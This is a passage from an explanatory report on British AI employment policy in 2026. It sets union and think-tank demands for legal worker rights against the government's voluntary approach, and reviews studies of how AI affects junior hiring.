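The position of the Early Careers Jobs Alliance is less clear. Kendall had set it up five months earlier to deal with the problem of entry-level jobs. When Fookes asked specifically about those jobs, Western gave a long list of schemes, including training at data centres, but did not mention the Alliance.

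## How unions and economists answered

Unions agreed with Kendall that workers should have a say over AI, but wanted the law to guarantee it. Economists and politicians argued about how many jobs AI had already eliminated and how many it might eliminate.

### Consultation or legal rights

At the AI Adoption Summit in June 2026, Kendall said of workers that change should be done "with them and not to them". Ten days earlier, Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions, had used almost the same words in a press release from IPPR (2026). But Nowak also said that AI must be "designed, governed and negotiated by and for workers", whereas Kendall asked employers to have conversations with their staff and unions. An employer can more easily go ahead with its original plan after a conversation than after a negotiation.

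Kendall and Nowak also drew different lessons from the Industrial Revolution. Kendall credited later decisions by government and others with improving workers' lives. Nowak said that wages stagnated for fifty years while profits soared, until the labour movement forced a change. If he is right, workers gained when they acquired power, which is a reason to give it to them early.

Kendall's June package relied on encouragement and did not oblige employers to consult workers. It included a national prize for organisations that use AI in ways that help workers. In the launch press release, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, the UK government promised that workers "can have a say".

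The TUC called the measures "tentative first steps", according to Morning Star's *Labour’s AI support package lacks ‘concrete action,’ unions say*. Kate Bell, its assistant general secretary, thought the announcements on skills and early careers were "a good start" but wanted workers to have legal rights over how employers introduce AI. The TUC's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, its evidence to a Commons committee, set out what that would involve:

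- a statutory right for unions to bargain over new technology, including AI
- worker-elected directors in a third of board seats at firms with more than 250 employees
- an AI and Employment Bill, which would require employers to assess AI's impact on their workplace, keep humans in charge of high-risk decisions and respect stronger rights over workers' data
- higher taxes on wealth, capital gains and banks, so that the public gets part of what the TUC calls the "digital dividend"

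The TUC argues, in part, that ignoring workers is inefficient. Its *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) describes a system that the Legal Aid Agency introduced in 2016 to assess barristers' fee claims automatically. The agency did not consult its case workers. The system got 19% of claims wrong, compared with 3% for the case workers, and a union representative was central to finding the problem.

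This example supports Kendall's remark that workers often know best where innovation is needed. It is weaker support for a law, because sensible employers should want to consult workers anyway if doing so benefits the business. The case for a law is strongest where the interests of employers and workers conflict. A firm might listen carefully to its staff about which software works, then use that software to employ a third fewer of them. Employers also don't seem to consult much voluntarily. In a survey that IPPR published with its proposals, half of workers said they had no say in decisions about AI at work.

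IPPR, Kendall's former employer, proposed something between her position and the TUC's. It wanted a legal duty on employers to tell workers and unions how they use AI and to consult them about it. This is weaker than a bargaining right, since employers could still go ahead despite objections, but workers and unions would know how AI was being used. IPPR also proposed "portable benefits", a fund that each worker could spend on things like training or legal support, and a worker support levy to pay for retraining, worker representation and help during disruption.

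The shopworkers' union Usdaw, which has about 370,000 members, was warmer about the speech. Usdaw (2026) welcomed Kendall's commitment to partnership but said it was "too cheap and easy to make workers redundant in the UK", and that this encouraged bad employers to dismiss people instead of retraining them. It asked for better statutory redundancy pay, an AI employment law and a new fund for training through unions. Higher redundancy pay would make retraining cheaper relative to dismissal, and would help people who still lost their jobs. But it might also make employers more cautious about hiring, and it would not help young people who were never hired.

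Prospect worked on that last problem through government schemes. Mike Clancy, its leader and a co-chair of the Early Careers Jobs Alliance, had joined the expert panel for Kendall's Future of Work Unit in January. In Markson (2026), *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, Clancy asked for a "real voice" for the workforce and a coordinated plan, so that cutting junior jobs now would not leave a shortage of senior staff later. The TUC had also agreed to join the panel. The unions accepted partnership with the government but kept asking for legislation.

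Business groups do not appear to have published an estimate of what these rights would cost. The employers' group the CBI sat on the same panel as the TUC and was leading a taskforce on faster adoption. The trade body techUK, in *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*, described the summit as a deliberate shift "from ambition to adoption". The obvious business objection is that a firm that has to negotiate over each new tool may adopt it later than a foreign rival. The TUC would answer that British adoption is already "broad but shallow", in large part because workers are excluded, though neither side has put a number on its claim.

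Kendall does not explain in the published text of her summit speech why she stopped short of a law. A likely reason is her goal of the fastest AI adoption in the G7.

### What the studies found

The main British evidence on displacement comes from Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London. He used millions of job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. He explained in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that he began with existing ratings of which tasks in each occupation AI could do in half the time. He averaged the resulting exposure scores across each firm's staff and compared more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The two groups had followed similar trends in employment, vacancies and pay until then, but gradually diverged afterwards.

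Vickers reported that highly exposed firms reduced employment by 4.5% on average, and that junior posts, which fell by 5.8%, accounted for almost all of the effect. Because the method compares firms with one another, these figures are best read as differences between more and less exposed firms, not as job losses across Britain. Some of the people whom exposed firms did not hire will have found work at other firms.

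Klein Teeselink found the effect mostly in high-wage industries and occupations. In low-wage ones, exposed and unexposed firms behaved similarly. This pattern fits the fears Kendall reported about graduate jobs in finance and law better than those about hospitality and retail.

The TUC also cites the study's finding that average pay in the exposed firms rose by more than £1,300, as an example of AI lifting the wages of existing staff. But the average could also have risen because the firms employed fewer juniors, even if nobody got a rise. Klein Teeselink himself told Singh that salaries had fallen in exposed firms and occupations.

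He also cautioned that his results "could all just reflect uncertainty", because firms that don't know whether they will need people in a few years may stop hiring now. In that case, AI would be holding back recruitment without yet doing the work. Graduates would find it just as hard to get a job, but hiring might recover if employers decide they need people after all.

The best-known American study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records, which are more reliable than online profiles. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, and found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% even in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

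Workers aged 22 to 25 fared much worse. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their peers' employment in less exposed ones. The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Employment in the exposed group fell by about 11% while employment in the other group grew by about 10%, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. So roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations.

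Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had mainly hired fewer young people, not dismissed more of them. Employment declined in occupations where people use AI mostly to automate tasks, but was flat or rising where they use it mostly to complement their own work. This contrast is some of the better evidence that AI is involved in the declines, and it gives some support to Kendall's hope that AI would "enhance people's jobs".

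Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post of October 2026, that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment.

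### Why the findings can all be true

A fall in the number of people leaving their jobs helps explain the French result. Suppose a firm has 100 staff, and ten leave and ten join each year. If only seven leave and the firm hires only seven, it still has 100 staff, but three people who would have got a job there have not. Hiring has fallen by 30%, which a study of headcount alone would not detect.

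In November, Fookes asked about AI's effect on entry-level opportunities, and Western, the DWP minister, replied that there was "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". That is compatible with all three studies, because a firm that leaves a graduate post unfilled has not replaced a worker. But it was a poor answer to a question about entry-level opportunities, although Western did say the government was monitoring them.

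Results for firms can also differ from those for the whole economy. The ADP sample contains too many large firms and too few shops and restaurants to represent the United States, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. The gap also shrinks when they allow for the level of education in each occupation. This could mean something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is hurting them because it is good at what formal education teaches.

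The effects of AI are hardest to separate from those of a weak labour market. Firms often save money by freezing recruitment before they dismiss anyone, so newcomers suffer first in any slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that British employers were advertising about 10% fewer vacancies in the summer of 2026 than in January 2025, while creating jobs for experienced people with AI skills. IFOW cited an index that put vacancies in British occupations exposed to AI about 5.5% below the expected level in mid-2025, but warned that the index did not allow for changes to National Insurance, the payroll tax. City AM's *London workers most exposed to AI jobs cull* mentioned offshoring as another pressure, and quoted an employment report's finding that evidence of AI affecting young people "appears to be limited".

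Home working is another possible cause of the fall in entry-level hiring. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* gives figures for the US, Britain, Canada and Australia, where entry-level hires have fallen by 14% to 29% and senior hires have risen by 5% to 21%. A pattern found in such different countries probably has a shared cause, but that could be AI or home working, since all four adopted both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the American gap persisted when they controlled for remote work.

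Iscenko and Millet (2026) reject the AI diagnosis as "flawed". *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which reviews the conflicting studies, reports their finding that advertisements for junior and senior roles in exposed occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. ChatGPT came out more than six months after the decline began, so it cannot have started it, though it may have prolonged it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap they measured kept widening until mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that rates don't explain why the losses are in the jobs that AI automates.

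The fall in junior hiring in exposed occupations therefore looks real, and AI is probably one of its causes, but nobody has shown how much of the fall is due to AI. Rights to bargain over new technology and to higher redundancy pay mainly protect people who already have jobs, while the people losing out so far seem to be those trying to get one. A union could use a bargaining right to defend junior recruitment, but its members may care more about their own jobs. Clancy's workforce plan addresses the fall in junior hiring more directly.

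### Warnings about what comes next

IPPR's survey suggests that many more people have already lost jobs to AI. One in 25 workers said they had lost a job because of it. Across a workforce of just over 30 million, that would be about 1.2 million people, which is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. People who lose a job often can't tell how much AI had to do with it, and employers may not be frank about their reasons. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) notes that firms sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

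IPPR also estimated that AI could eventually displace up to eight million British jobs, or about a quarter of the total. This is an upper limit with no date, so hiring figures from 2026 cannot confirm or refute it.

The uncertainty is so wide partly because economists know little about how demand will respond when AI makes something cheaper. Klein Teeselink gave Singh the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten pieces of work a year at $10,000 each. If AI halves the time each piece takes, competition will probably halve the price. Researchers will then have more work than before if customers buy more than twice as much, and less if they buy less than that. Assembly lines created jobs in car making because so many more people could afford a car. Kendall's promise that new jobs would come depends partly on how many occupations follow that pattern, which Klein Teeselink called one of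 the big open questions in economics.

In a second study, of job advertisements in 39 countries, Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey found that postings for highly exposed occupations fell by an average of 6.1%, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). But Klein Teeselink told Singh that pay tends to rise where AI does the easy tasks, because the job gets harder and fewer people are qualified for it, and to fall where AI does the hard tasks, because more people can do the job.

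One of the more awkward warnings for the government came from Simon Johnson, the economist it chose to chair its new AI research institute. Johnson, a Nobel laureate and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, told the Financial Times that too many companies treat AI as a way to cut staff, according to Traders Union's *UK AI institute chair warns companies are using AI to replace white-collar*. He did not expect mass unemployment, but he feared another deep shock to workers whose skills become obsolete, especially young people and those on lower-middle incomes. His comment about companies concerns employers' intentions and doesn't contradict Western's statement about results, though the two differ a good deal in tone.

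Darren Jones, the former cabinet minister who had warned in September about falling tax revenues, gave figures for the risk in a lecture on 30 November, the same day as Kendall's essay. Jones (2026), in *A modern Britain*, cited Windfall Trust estimates that AI could affect between one and seven million British workers, depending on how fast firms adopt it. The cost could be up to £50 billion in lost tax and up to £20 billion in extra welfare spending. If both upper figures correspond to seven million workers, that is about £7,000 in lost tax and just under £3,000 in extra benefits per worker.

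Jones also said, without giving a source, that some businesses were considering laying off people with 10 to 15 years' experience and replacing them with younger, cheaper staff who are better with AI. American data so far show the opposite, with experienced workers keeping their jobs and young workers faring worse. Jones agreed with Kendall about the remedy. He rejected both halting AI and leaving it to the market, and wanted government to make the transition "pro-worker". The TUC's proposed taxes on wealth and IPPR's proposed levy are two possible ways to pay for that if revenue from taxing work falls.

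### What the AI Economics Institute can settle

In January, Kendall announced the Future of Work Unit, which would analyse AI's effect on the labour market and "bring together action across government" in a plan of practical help. IFOW's *DSIT Announcement* (2026) said the unit would also give timely advice on when ministers should bring in new policies.

The unit lasted less than five months as a separate body. On 8 June the government launched the AI Economics Institute, a joint research organisation of the Treasury and DSIT, which took over the unit and its work programme. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes the institute as "not a policy-setting body". Its two functions are to build the evidence and to model what different paths for AI would do to the economy. It keeps the unit's contacts with unions and businesses and a workstream on the future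 of work, but not an explicit duty to coordinate practical help. In November, Western said the AI taskforce set up in July was driving the government's overall strategy.

The change strengthened the research. The Treasury now had a stake in it, and the Budget later provided £23 million. The institute also took over the unit's access to LinkedIn data and agreed to work with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which can see what people use their AI models for.

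The obvious weakness of the institute's data from employers is that companies choose whether to share them. Thirty-three organisations signed up to share information about how they use AI under the UK government's voluntary *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). Several, such as Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce, sell AI products, and none is a supermarket or a hotel group. A company that plans to replace staff quietly has little reason to join. The institute is exploring what data it could get from the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics, which would be far more useful because firms can't opt out.

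With good enough data, the institute could compare hiring with headcount across the whole country, and check whether the fall in junior jobs tracks firms' actual use of AI or only their exposure to it. It might also test the TUC's claim that firms which involve their workers get more out of the technology. Ministers, not the institute, decide whether employers must consult workers, what redundancy should cost employers and who should pay for retraining. Kendall had already chosen to persuade employers to consult workers, rather than require it, before the institute published any research.
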